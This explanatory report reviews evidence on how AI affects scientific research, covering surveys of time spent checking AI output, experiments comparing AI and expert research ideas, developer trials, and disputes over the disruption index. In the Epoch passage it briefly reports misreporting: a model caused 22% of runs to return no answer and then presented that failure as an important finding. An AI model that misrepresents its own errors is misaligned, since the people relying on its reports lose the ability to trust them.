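Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. In Google's survey, 88% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he was surprised by how much time checking took. A scientist who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of them checking would have a little over five left.

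Checking takes different forms in different fields. A mathematician reads a proof and a programmer reviews code, but a biologist may have to run an experiment. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. Codreanu expects some of this work to remain as models improve, because clinical trials and repeated experiments are part of how science establishes results, regardless of where the idea came from.

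OpenAI's respondents had the same complaint. When asked about difficulties with using AI, 45.4% chose the time needed to check and correct its output, more than chose any other problem. In the message records, scientists followed up about 32% of requests, on average, by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. The rate was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that required more scientific expertise.

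A follow-up message is a rough sign that a scientist checked an answer. Asking for a friendlier tone in a cover letter counts as a follow-up, but running the code, looking up a reference or repeating a measurement doesn't, because these happen outside the chat. The two-thirds of requests without a follow-up therefore include some answers that scientists checked elsewhere and some that they never checked. For software, the unchecked share could be large. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes earlier research in which scientists tested their own code informally or, by the usual standards of software engineering, not at all, although many also checked it against the mathematics or a physical experiment.

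### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In Google's survey, 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved towards the later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, including about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

These answers support the argument that faster thinking leads to queues for testing, and they come from a company with little commercial reason to advertise the problem. But most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog, perhaps because they work in fields where a computer can both suggest and test hypotheses. Codreanu expects AI to speed up those fields most, although they still need computing time and good data.

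A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while its research speeds up. If it used to think of 20 hypotheses a year and test them all, and now thinks of 60 and tests 30, its backlog grows by 30 a year even though it tests 50% more than before. It may also be testing better hypotheses, if it can tell which ones are better. But if it still tests only 20 and chooses them no better than before, AI has only lengthened its list of untested hypotheses.

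The value of the backlog depends on the quality of its hypotheses, which the Google study did not examine. Codreanu suspects many are worth considering, since scientists bothered to put them in a queue. That seems weak evidence of quality when AI lets scientists produce plausible hypotheses with little effort. He also thinks AI could help rank the hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how much each criterion matters, and a laboratory that put feasibility first would test the easy, incremental hypotheses first and leave the uncertain ones until last.

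OpenAI's survey indicates that more time, staff and funding would shorten the queue. Asked to name up to three constraints on their research, 51.8% of respondents chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% chose a lack of funding, and only 25.5% chose difficulty in validating or reproducing results. These answers fit Google's finding better than the low figure for validation might suggest, because laboratories need time, staff and money to run more experiments.

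### Why 98% expect faster discovery

In the OpenAI study's most widely reported result, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with AI. About 22% expected it to take three years or less, and another 50% expected four to seven years. Among mathematicians and statisticians, 31% expected three years or less, compared with 10% of engineers.

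A discovery that takes four to seven years instead of ten arrives 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. That range includes the 1.9-fold speedup that the same people thought AI gave them on their own tasks. Many of them may have assumed that a whole discovery speeds up about as much as the tasks they use AI for, though bottlenecks make that doubtful. The reasons they gave fit this explanation. Of the 367 reasons, 52% concerned getting research tasks done faster, 23% finding more promising questions and 14% exploring a wider range of questions. But they may have been thinking of future models, which could do tasks that today's models can't.

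The question's wording also limits what the answers can show about the kind of progress, because it covers only when a discovery that people would have made anyway will arrive. The answers can't account for a theory that nobody would have thought of without AI, or one that nobody will think of because AI kept everyone busy with other work.

### Who proposes the ideas

About 68% of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT or Codex to explore or refine research ideas. To be counted, a scientist had to send at least three relevant messages in a little under five weeks, a low threshold given that the average scientist sent about 320 scientific messages in that time. In an earlier sample, from June and July 2026, generating ideas and hypotheses accounted for about 7% of requests to ChatGPT. Using AI to think about research ideas is therefore common, but it makes up a small share of overall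 use.

In these conversations, people usually supplied the starting point. The scientist brought a specific question in about 35% of the messages about ideas, and asked the model to improve an existing idea in another 36%. In 23% the scientist asked the model to propose something to investigate, and about 6% fitted none of these categories. Liao and colleagues found that people commonly asked the model for ideas when exploring possible directions, but typically brought their own question or idea when developing a particular research question.

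That division of labour could matter more than one would expect from the 23%, because a choice of direction affects all the work that follows. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, worries that scientists who get their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. The OpenAI team couldn't check this because, to protect scientists' privacy, it saw only how software had classified each message, not its text. The team knows how often scientists asked for ideas, but not whether many of them got the same ones. More than a quarter of the scientists also used AI to assess manuscripts. If the models do favour familiar topics, that bias could affect both what people study and how reviewers judge the results.

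### Safer projects and wider reading

In its survey, Google asked scientists more directly about the direction of research, and their answers seem to conflict. About half said AI encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work, but most also reported better access to insights from other disciplines, broader research agendas and greater ambition.

Both findings could be true. A chemist who borrows a statistical method from genetics to make a small improvement to a catalyst is drawing on another field but still working on a safe project. Codreanu suggests that AI broadens what scientists in a field can imagine by bringing together research from several disciplines, while individuals choosing their next project face different pressures. In Gamble's account, the answers about ambition concerned scientists' fields, while the answers about safer projects concerned their own work.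 The latter are probably more reliable, because people know their own projects much better than their field, and excitement about AI may influence their impression of the field.

These findings fit the prediction in Gans's model that scientists take shorter steps to stay within the AI's range. They confirm it only weakly, because "safer" could also mean that a project is less likely to fail for boring reasons, such as a programming mistake. A safe project is also not the same as a sustaining one, since accidents in routine work have sometimes led to new paradigms. About half of the scientists reported no push towards safer projects.

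The caution may come partly from the scientists. If they tend to prefer the ideas most likely to be true to the most novel ones, an AI system that offers both cautious and adventurous ideas could still encourage cautious research. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses related to one of their own published papers for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. Some of the hypotheses were reworded from the paper, and AI had proposed the others after processing its content. Ratings like these could help show how scientists compare AI's ideas with their own.

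They are an imperfect guide to how people choose projects, though. The authors had already finished the research and knew how it had turned out, which could make hypotheses like their own seem more probable. Careers and funding also affect what scientists choose to work on for the next three years. Chris Liao, the OpenAI study's lead author, considers it an important open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers and how much influence they have there. Answering it would mean following projects from the first conversation to publication, and then seeing who builds on them.

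## Controlled experiments on ideas and research work

A scientist who reports that AI saves seven hours a week is estimating how long the work would have taken without it. Controlled experiments avoid relying on such estimates by giving AI to some people but not to others, or by comparing AI's ideas with people's. Reviewers usually score the results without knowing which involved AI. These experiments have measured how fast people work, how good the results are and how novel ideas look to other researchers, but they have not measured disruption in any of its three senses.

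### Research ideas before and after testing

The best-known experiment on research ideas, Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), compared project proposals from 49 researchers with proposals from an AI system. The researchers worked in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and each was paid to propose a project on one of seven topics, such as making language models more accurate about facts. For each of their proposals, the AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, produced one on the same topic. It looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10.

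AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation, so if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for an AI idea would be higher than one for an expert's idea about five times in eight. AI's ideas scored slightly worse on feasibility and slightly better overall, but neither difference was statistically significant.

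The experts probably had better ideas than the ones they submitted. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were good or bad only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A novel proposal is of little use if the method doesn't work, so in a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of AI's ideas and 19 of the experts'. The researchers chose their topics but were assigned ideas at random. Each spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers and code blind.

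| Average score, 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI's scores fell significantly further than the experts' on all four measures, which is good evidence that AI's ideas lost their lead. The evidence that they ended up worse is weaker. With each idea counted once, none of the final differences was significant. With every review counted separately, AI's ideas scored significantly worse on everything in the table except novelty, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

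Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had the results, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the researchers who carried out the ideas changed details of the experiments but not the central methods. A method may look less original once someone has written it in code, or disappointing results may have lowered every score, including novelty.

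Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the result. People spent less time on AI's ideas than on human ideas, an average of 94 hours against 113, but reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. In six of the projects based on AI's ideas, people replaced an expensive test on human volunteers with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusion.

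AI's ideas led on novelty by 0.87 points before the experiments but trailed by 0.17 afterwards, a deficit too small to distinguish from zero with 43 projects. All the ideas concerned prompting, or finding better ways to instruct an existing language model. That made them cheap to test, but most would have been sustaining innovations even if they had worked.

### Tests with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models, including small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models searched literature published through 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers people published in 2026.

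Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored lower than the papers by 4 points on presentation, 9 on contribution, 12 on feasibility and 20 on expected success. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on presentation and contribution but lower on feasibility and expected success. That resembles the earlier finding that AI's ideas look better than they turn out to be. However, these reviewers were only predicting success, and they saw just 16 proposals from each model.

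The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because researchers rarely publish ideas that fail. The blinding was also imperfect, since in 86% of reviews of AI proposals the reviewer correctly guessed that AI had written the proposal. The scores may therefore partly reflect reviewers' opinions of AI.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the proposals anticipated the 2026 papers. On average, the proposals matched the papers at only 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. They identified the same problems far more often than the same solutions. One such problem was the time some AI models lose fetching parts of themselves, called experts, from slower memory. The human researchers retrained the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal was to predict which experts the model would need, without changing the model, while another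 also involved retraining the selector.

The gap is much smaller in a looser comparison. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI's ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that marked the next year's research frontier, while human papers building on the same starting papers covered 36.5%. Keywords mostly show what a project is about, so the smaller gap fits the finding that models are better at choosing problems than solutions.

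Matching is a dubious measure of originality, though, since an idea that nobody else had would score zero. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that others had missed. Reviewers rated their expected success at 47, compared with 54 for the matched ones, which suggests that most were not. But reviewers may doubt an idea just because it is unfamiliar.

If AI can easily test its own ideas, their average quality matters less. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each propose 50 ways to improve an AI system, then write and run the code. The best of each 50 could beat the original method. This is the prioritised search described in the economic models, with tests that are very easy to run. It works best where a computer can do the testing and everyone agrees on how to score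 the results.

Beating a baseline is easier than matching a good new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In that technique, an AI system learns from its own mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains. But Owen and Bye tested only one technique and chose it because it worked, so an average research team might not have matched it either.

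Most scientists use AI as an assistant and don't adopt its ideas unchanged. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) compared 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some working with AI and some without. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality, while a week of revision improved both groups' proposals. This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one case out of 20.

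When GPT-4.1 judged the same proposals, it rated the AI-assisted ones higher. *HindSight* (2026), which scores ideas by whether they match influential later papers, also found that AI judges overrate ideas that merely sound novel and underrate those that anticipate real trends. A laboratory that let AI both propose and choose its projects could therefore end up with many that sound impressive but produce nothing useful.

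### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

An AI tool can improve each person's ideas while making a group's ideas less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser showed this in 2024 with an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some writers could request up to five ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories as about 8% more novel than those by writers without AI. However, the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another.

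De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, give two explanations. A model's training favours typical answers, so it can give different people similar suggestions. Reading those suggestions also makes it harder for people to think of their own alternatives.

Research ideas have the same problem. For the 2024 experiment, the AI system wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though its instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for no repeats.

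But how similar AI-generated ideas are to each other depends a lot on how people use the models. Zhong and colleagues scored sets of ideas for variety on a scale from 0 to 100, and papers on machine learning systems written by people got 85. K2 Horizon, the newest model in their test, got 49 when it chose its own subjects and 83 when the researchers assigned a different topic to each batch of proposals. De Freitas and colleagues report that telling a model to list short ideas and then make them bolder and more distinct increases variety, while the same instruction has almost no effect on people. Another method is to have the model answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps.

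If AI makes ideas better but less varied, the chance that any of them succeeds can fall. Suppose ten laboratories pursue ten different ideas, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If AI led all ten to the same idea, and that idea had a 20% chance, the chance of success would be 20%. Real laboratories would never converge completely, and testing an idea several times has some value. Still, a new paradigm may begin with an idea that most people consider unpromising, so it matters whether anyone pursues such ideas.

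### Why novelty is not disruption

Reviewers can judge an idea's novelty as soon as they read the proposal, by comparing it with earlier work, but disruption depends on the idea's effect on later work. It usually takes years for people to adopt a new theory or technology widely enough to show whether it has replaced its predecessor. The disruption index needs later citations for the same reason.

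Reviewers also judge proposals by the standards of the existing paradigm. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, geologists could see that the idea was novel, but most rejected it because he couldn't convincingly explain what moved them. Half a century later, plate tectonics made moving continents central to geology. A review panel in 1912 would probably have scored his idea high on novelty and low on feasibility, and reviewers rate many bad ideas in roughly the same way.

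Small samples are another obstacle. If one research idea in a thousand led to a new paradigm, a set of 24 ideas would have about a 2% chance of including one. If AI tripled the rate, the chance would be only about 7%. The 2025 follow-up could therefore have missed even a large increase or decrease in disruptive innovation due to AI.

More thorough reviews improve quality but don't solve these problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then review the agent's work. They know the question unusually well, but each review takes days, so the test could use only two papers. The agent also starts from a question that people have already chosen, whereas new paradigms often begin when someone chooses a different question.

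### Experiments on real work

The largest experiment in company product development took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) randomly assigned 776 employees to work on real product problems for a day, alone or in pairs, with or without a general language model. Expert judges rated the solutions. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. So on average, AI helped a person at least as much as a colleague did.

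AI also changed the kind of solution people proposed. Without it, research staff leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. An employee who can draw on both kinds of knowledge may combine ideas that used to be confined to separate departments, but the departments also become somewhat less distinct. The experiment ended with proposals, so it doesn't show which products would have worked or whether any would have been disruptive in the market sense.

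Research also depends on software, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested whether AI helps experienced programmers write it faster. In its 2025 trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on those tasks. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to be careful with the self-reported time savings in surveys.

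The slowdown does not apply to more recent tools. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. The uncertainty ranges of both estimates included no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the time saved, because some developers refused to work without AI and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. These problems get worse as AI improves, because few people will agree to random assignment if it might mean spending a week on a job that AI can do in an hour. Coding agents have become far more capable since the follow-up, so its figures are out of date too.

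Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has given models its own staff's work and graded the output by the standard it applies to employees. The leading models in its October 2026 test met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

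In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

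Those habits favour sustaining work, because a researcher who takes an existing idea and stops at the first acceptable result will seldom find out that the idea is wrong. Relying on first attempts may be the easier habit to fix, since a laboratory can tell an agent to try 50 approaches and test them all. It is harder to get the agent to recognise which unexpected result matters. An output that fails Epoch's standard can still save a person time, so these grades don't measure how much AI speeds up research.

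### The paper on a materials laboratory

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) appeared to show AI's effect on actual discoveries and products, which the other experiments could not. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product prototypes using the new materials rose by 17%.

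He also reported that their inventions were more radical, with less familiar structures in the materials, more new technical terms in the patents, and a larger share of prototypes that started new product lines. These results contradicted the view that AI trained on existing materials would lead scientists to similar ones. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the paper's data, or in the research itself. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public preprint server and from the journal considering it, and said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It did not disclose the review's findings, citing student privacy. MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in the paper for their guidance, also said they had no confidence in it.

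None of the paper's figures, even the less surprising ones, can therefore be used as evidence. The paper had looked like the only large randomised experiment to follow AI-assisted inventions from design to prototype, but losing it is not evidence that AI makes inventions less radical. The remaining experiments each cover part of that process. Si and colleagues tested each idea for about 100 hours, but only in one narrow area of AI research. The employees at Procter & Gamble worked on real products, but only for a day. METR's developers did real work over a longer period, but mostly improved existing software.

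## Citation studies of AI-assisted research

Unlike experiments that last days or weeks, citation records cover decades and tens of millions of papers, and they show which earlier work later researchers built on. The main weakness of citation studies is that scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those who use it may have been more productive anyway. Some of these studies apply the disruption index, which measures disruption in the citation sense. Others measure how much scientists publish, how novel each paper is or how widely a group of papers ranges.

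### How the disruption index works

The index sorts later papers into three groups, usually over the five years after the paper of interest came out:

disruption index = (ni − nj) / (ni + nj + nk)

where

- ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources;
- nj is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources;
- nk is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the paper.

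If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 5 cite both the paper and its sources, and 5 cite only the sources, the index is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25.

The third group affects the index even though its authors may never have read the paper. If one of the sources were famous, so that nk was 485 instead of 5, the index would fall to 0.01. Some researchers therefore leave nk out, which gives 0.33 in both cases.

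When a paper has no recorded sources, nj and nk are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology were becoming less disruptive. They scored the disruptiveness of about 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and the average score fell in every major field. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed, so their share shrank as the total grew. This would fit Bloom and colleagues' finding that steady progress takes more and more research.

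The most serious criticism concerns papers with no recorded sources. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) noticed that a software bug had dropped every paper with a perfect score of 1 from one of the original charts, although the calculations included them. These papers numbered about 972,000, or 4.3% of the sample. In a similar public database, 97% of the papers with perfect scores had no recorded sources. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work, but those citations were missing from the database. Old records have more of these gaps, so old papers look more disruptive than they were. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

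As a rough calculation, if these papers make up 4.3% of all papers and each scores 1, they add 0.043 to the overall average. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) put that average at 0.040 in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, so the other 96% of papers must average about zero.

Even so, Park and colleagues argue that the decline is real. They applied the critics' correction for missing sources to the original data, and the adjusted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. They also found that about a fifth of the critics' records that they could match to another database were not research. The critics' data included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that the critics had looked up, 48 were also in the commercial database used in the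 2023 study, which had the references for 45 of them.

*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to call the data errors a partial cause of the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, told his university's news service (VUB, 2026) that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline but doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Funk told INSEAD, the business school where Park works, that the interesting question now is why disruptiveness is declining.

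Longer reference lists could also lower the index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The more sources a paper lists, the more later papers cite at least one of them, so nk grows and pushes the index towards zero whatever the paper contains. Their comparison of two formats of the same journal, which differed mainly in length, supported this explanation. After adjusting for reference-list length, they found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, but the change from 1995 to 2015 was 0.00045, which is too small to matter.

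Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, reply that this period comes after the steepest part of the decline. They inventory 105 studies, a large majority of which report a decline. Three of the paper's five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk, so they were partly judging how well their own finding had held up. The studies are also not fully independent, because twenty used the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and longer reference lists would affect them all.

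Some studies in the inventory don't use citations. They measure, for example, the similarity of car models or Japanese woodblock prints, and they also report declines. The economist James Bessen found that a top American firm's risk of losing its place to a rival had more than halved since the late 1990s. This is useful independent evidence, but it is closer to the market sense of disruption, and an industry can adopt a new technology without new firms taking the lead.

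The average score has probably fallen, but it is unclear how much of the fall comes from changes in research and how much from record-keeping and longer reference lists. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or researchers in different subfields not reading each other's work. Differences in scores between AI-assisted papers and other papers may therefore reflect what the papers cite as well as what they discover.

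### How scientists who use AI fare

The best-known study of AI's effect on the scientific literature is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

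Hao and colleagues trained a small language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41 million papers from their titles and abstracts. They trained it first on papers from well-known AI journals and conferences, then on papers from a longer list of AI publications that the model had helped to identify. To check its accuracy, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one. Measured against their labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI-assisted paper and flagged no others. It flagged 310,957 of the 41 million papers, or 0.75%.

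AI papers are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly flagged one in 500 papers that don't use AI, about 82,000 papers, more than a quarter of all those it flagged, would be errors. The model also misses scientists who use AI but don't mention it in the abstract, and most people probably don't mention a chatbot that helped with their code. Yian Yin of Cornell University, who studies the use of language models in research, said in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, a news story about the study, that the variety of AI tools and uses makes these patterns extremely hard to quantify.

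Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Teams on AI papers were smaller, mainly because they included two junior scientists on average instead of three.

A threefold difference in output is far more than the time savings in surveys could explain. Much of the difference probably comes from which scientists use AI, and some could come from how AI users are identified. In publication records, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a paper that involves AI, so scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted. Suppose every paper had a 2% chance of involving AI, and AI had no effect on output. A scientist with five papers would have a 10% chance of counting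 as an AI user, while one with fifty papers would have a 64% chance. AI users would then look much more productive than other scientists.

Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar and found that the advantage remained. Early success is therefore less likely to explain the whole advantage, but AI users could still have gained more funding, larger laboratories or better data later. The team acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause and effect.

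Following the same people over time gives smaller figures. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues used the wording of preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) to estimate when each author began writing with a language model. Authors' output then rose by about a third on a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half on servers for biology and the social sciences. Even these figures could overstate AI's effect, because an author might start using it during an unusually busy period.

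Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality. Among papers that seemed to be written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to end up in a journal, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Readers who used to skip badly written papers now have to look more closely at the research itself, and they have more papers to get through. If part of the extra output is weaker work in good prose, counting papers will exaggerate how much AI speeds up progress.

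### Old and new kinds of AI

Hao and colleagues count a wide range of methods as AI. The most common in their data include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which dates from 1901 and summarises many measurements as a few numbers. Many researchers would call these ordinary statistics. Neural networks for image recognition are also common, and their data also include large language models.

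The records cover 45 years, and only the last two or so fall in the generative AI period, which Hao and colleagues date from 2023. They found similar results for those years but call that part of the analysis preliminary. Their findings therefore mostly describe software that finds patterns in large datasets. Such software can be expected to draw scientists towards subjects where data already exist. A research agent that can read papers from several fields, write programs and plan new measurements may have a different effect.

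Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, tried harder to separate research that uses AI from research that only discusses it. They examined 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024, including the social sciences and humanities. A language model extracted the sentences describing methods from each abstract, then judged whether any of those methods was AI. A paper that only discussed the ethics of chatbots, for example, would not count as AI-assisted research.

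Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI-assisted work was concentrated in relatively few topics. It relied heavily on conventional statistics. It often cited computer science but didn't cite other outside fields more than usual. It received more citations than other work, and journals retracted it more often, except in some areas of physical science and engineering. The higher retraction rate is a good reason not to treat extra citations as proof of better research. It doesn't mean that most AI-assisted papers are bad, because retractions are rare and a popular subject may attract more scrutiny.

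### How widely AI research ranges

Hao and colleagues compared the breadth of AI research with that of other work using a measure they call knowledge extent. A second language model turned the title and abstract of each paper into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers took 1,000 AI papers from a field, averaged their coordinates to find the centre, and measured how far the furthest paper was from it. They did the same for 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated the comparison 1,000 times.

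On a one-dimensional map, papers at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 have their centre at 4, and the furthest is 10 away, so their knowledge extent is 10. Without the last paper, the centre and the extent would both be 1.5. Because one unusual paper can make such a difference, the result is more reliable for the team having taken many samples and found the same result with a second measure, of how evenly the papers spread out.

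The typical knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Knowledge extent is a distance, and the team didn't count topics, so the figure doesn't show that AI cut the number of research topics by 4.63%.

This does not show that AI made science as a whole narrower. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so a thousand papers that used electron microscopes would probably lie closer together than a thousand chosen at random. Most AI papers are also recent, while the other papers cover more decades and may range more widely for that reason. The similar pattern since 2023, however, suggests that dates are not the whole explanation. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, and they would narrow science only if their authors would otherwise have worked on more varied subjects. A better test would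 follow the same scientists before and after they adopted AI.

The study has stronger evidence about where scientists use AI. They used it most on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. This supports the economic models that predict research will narrow when AI works best near existing knowledge. Scientists could also neglect some basic questions. Hao and colleagues give the origins of natural phenomena as an example, because data about them are scarce.

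### Why papers that cite AI research rarely cite each other

Hao and colleagues also looked at how papers that cite the same work relate to one another. They calculated

engagement = citations between the citing papers / possible citations between them

Ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If it does so in 9 pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for papers that cited AI research, which in this example would mean about 7 citations instead of 9.

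Hao and colleagues conclude that AI research gathers "lonely crowds" around popular topics, with many people working on similar problems without building on each other's results. Papers in a new field, by contrast, normally cite one another heavily. Hao and colleagues also found that two papers that cite the same work are usually closer together on the map if one also cites the other, but the closest pairs of all didn't cite each other. Some researchers may therefore be repeating work they don't know about.

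However, a useful tool would also produce low engagement. A malaria researcher and a plant biologist may both cite AlphaFold and have no reason to cite each other. One of the study's results fits this explanation. Papers that cite an AI paper range about 3.5% further from it than papers that cite a non-AI paper range from that paper. Each AI paper therefore leads to slightly more varied research, even though AI papers as a group lie closer together. A tool that helps many established fields like this would mostly produce sustaining innovation at first, although it might also help some of them make a disruptive discovery.

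Researchers could test the two explanations by separating AI papers that introduce a method from those that report a finding. If engagement were low only for methods, the lonely crowds would mostly be people using the same tool. If it were also low for findings, we would have more reason to worry that nobody is developing the results.

### AI-assisted writing and the disruption index

Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, measured disruption directly in about two million biomedical and life-science articles from 2021 to 2024. They estimated how much of each article's text resembled a language model's output, then compared papers by the same author in the same field. The result at first looks much better for AI.

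In 2021, papers with more AI-like text had lower disruption scores. The link nearly vanished in 2022 and was positive in 2023 and 2024. When an author's share of AI-like text rose by 20 percentage points, their disruption score rose by about 0.03 on average. This compares each author with themselves, so it rules out the explanation that naturally disruptive scientists adopted AI sooner.

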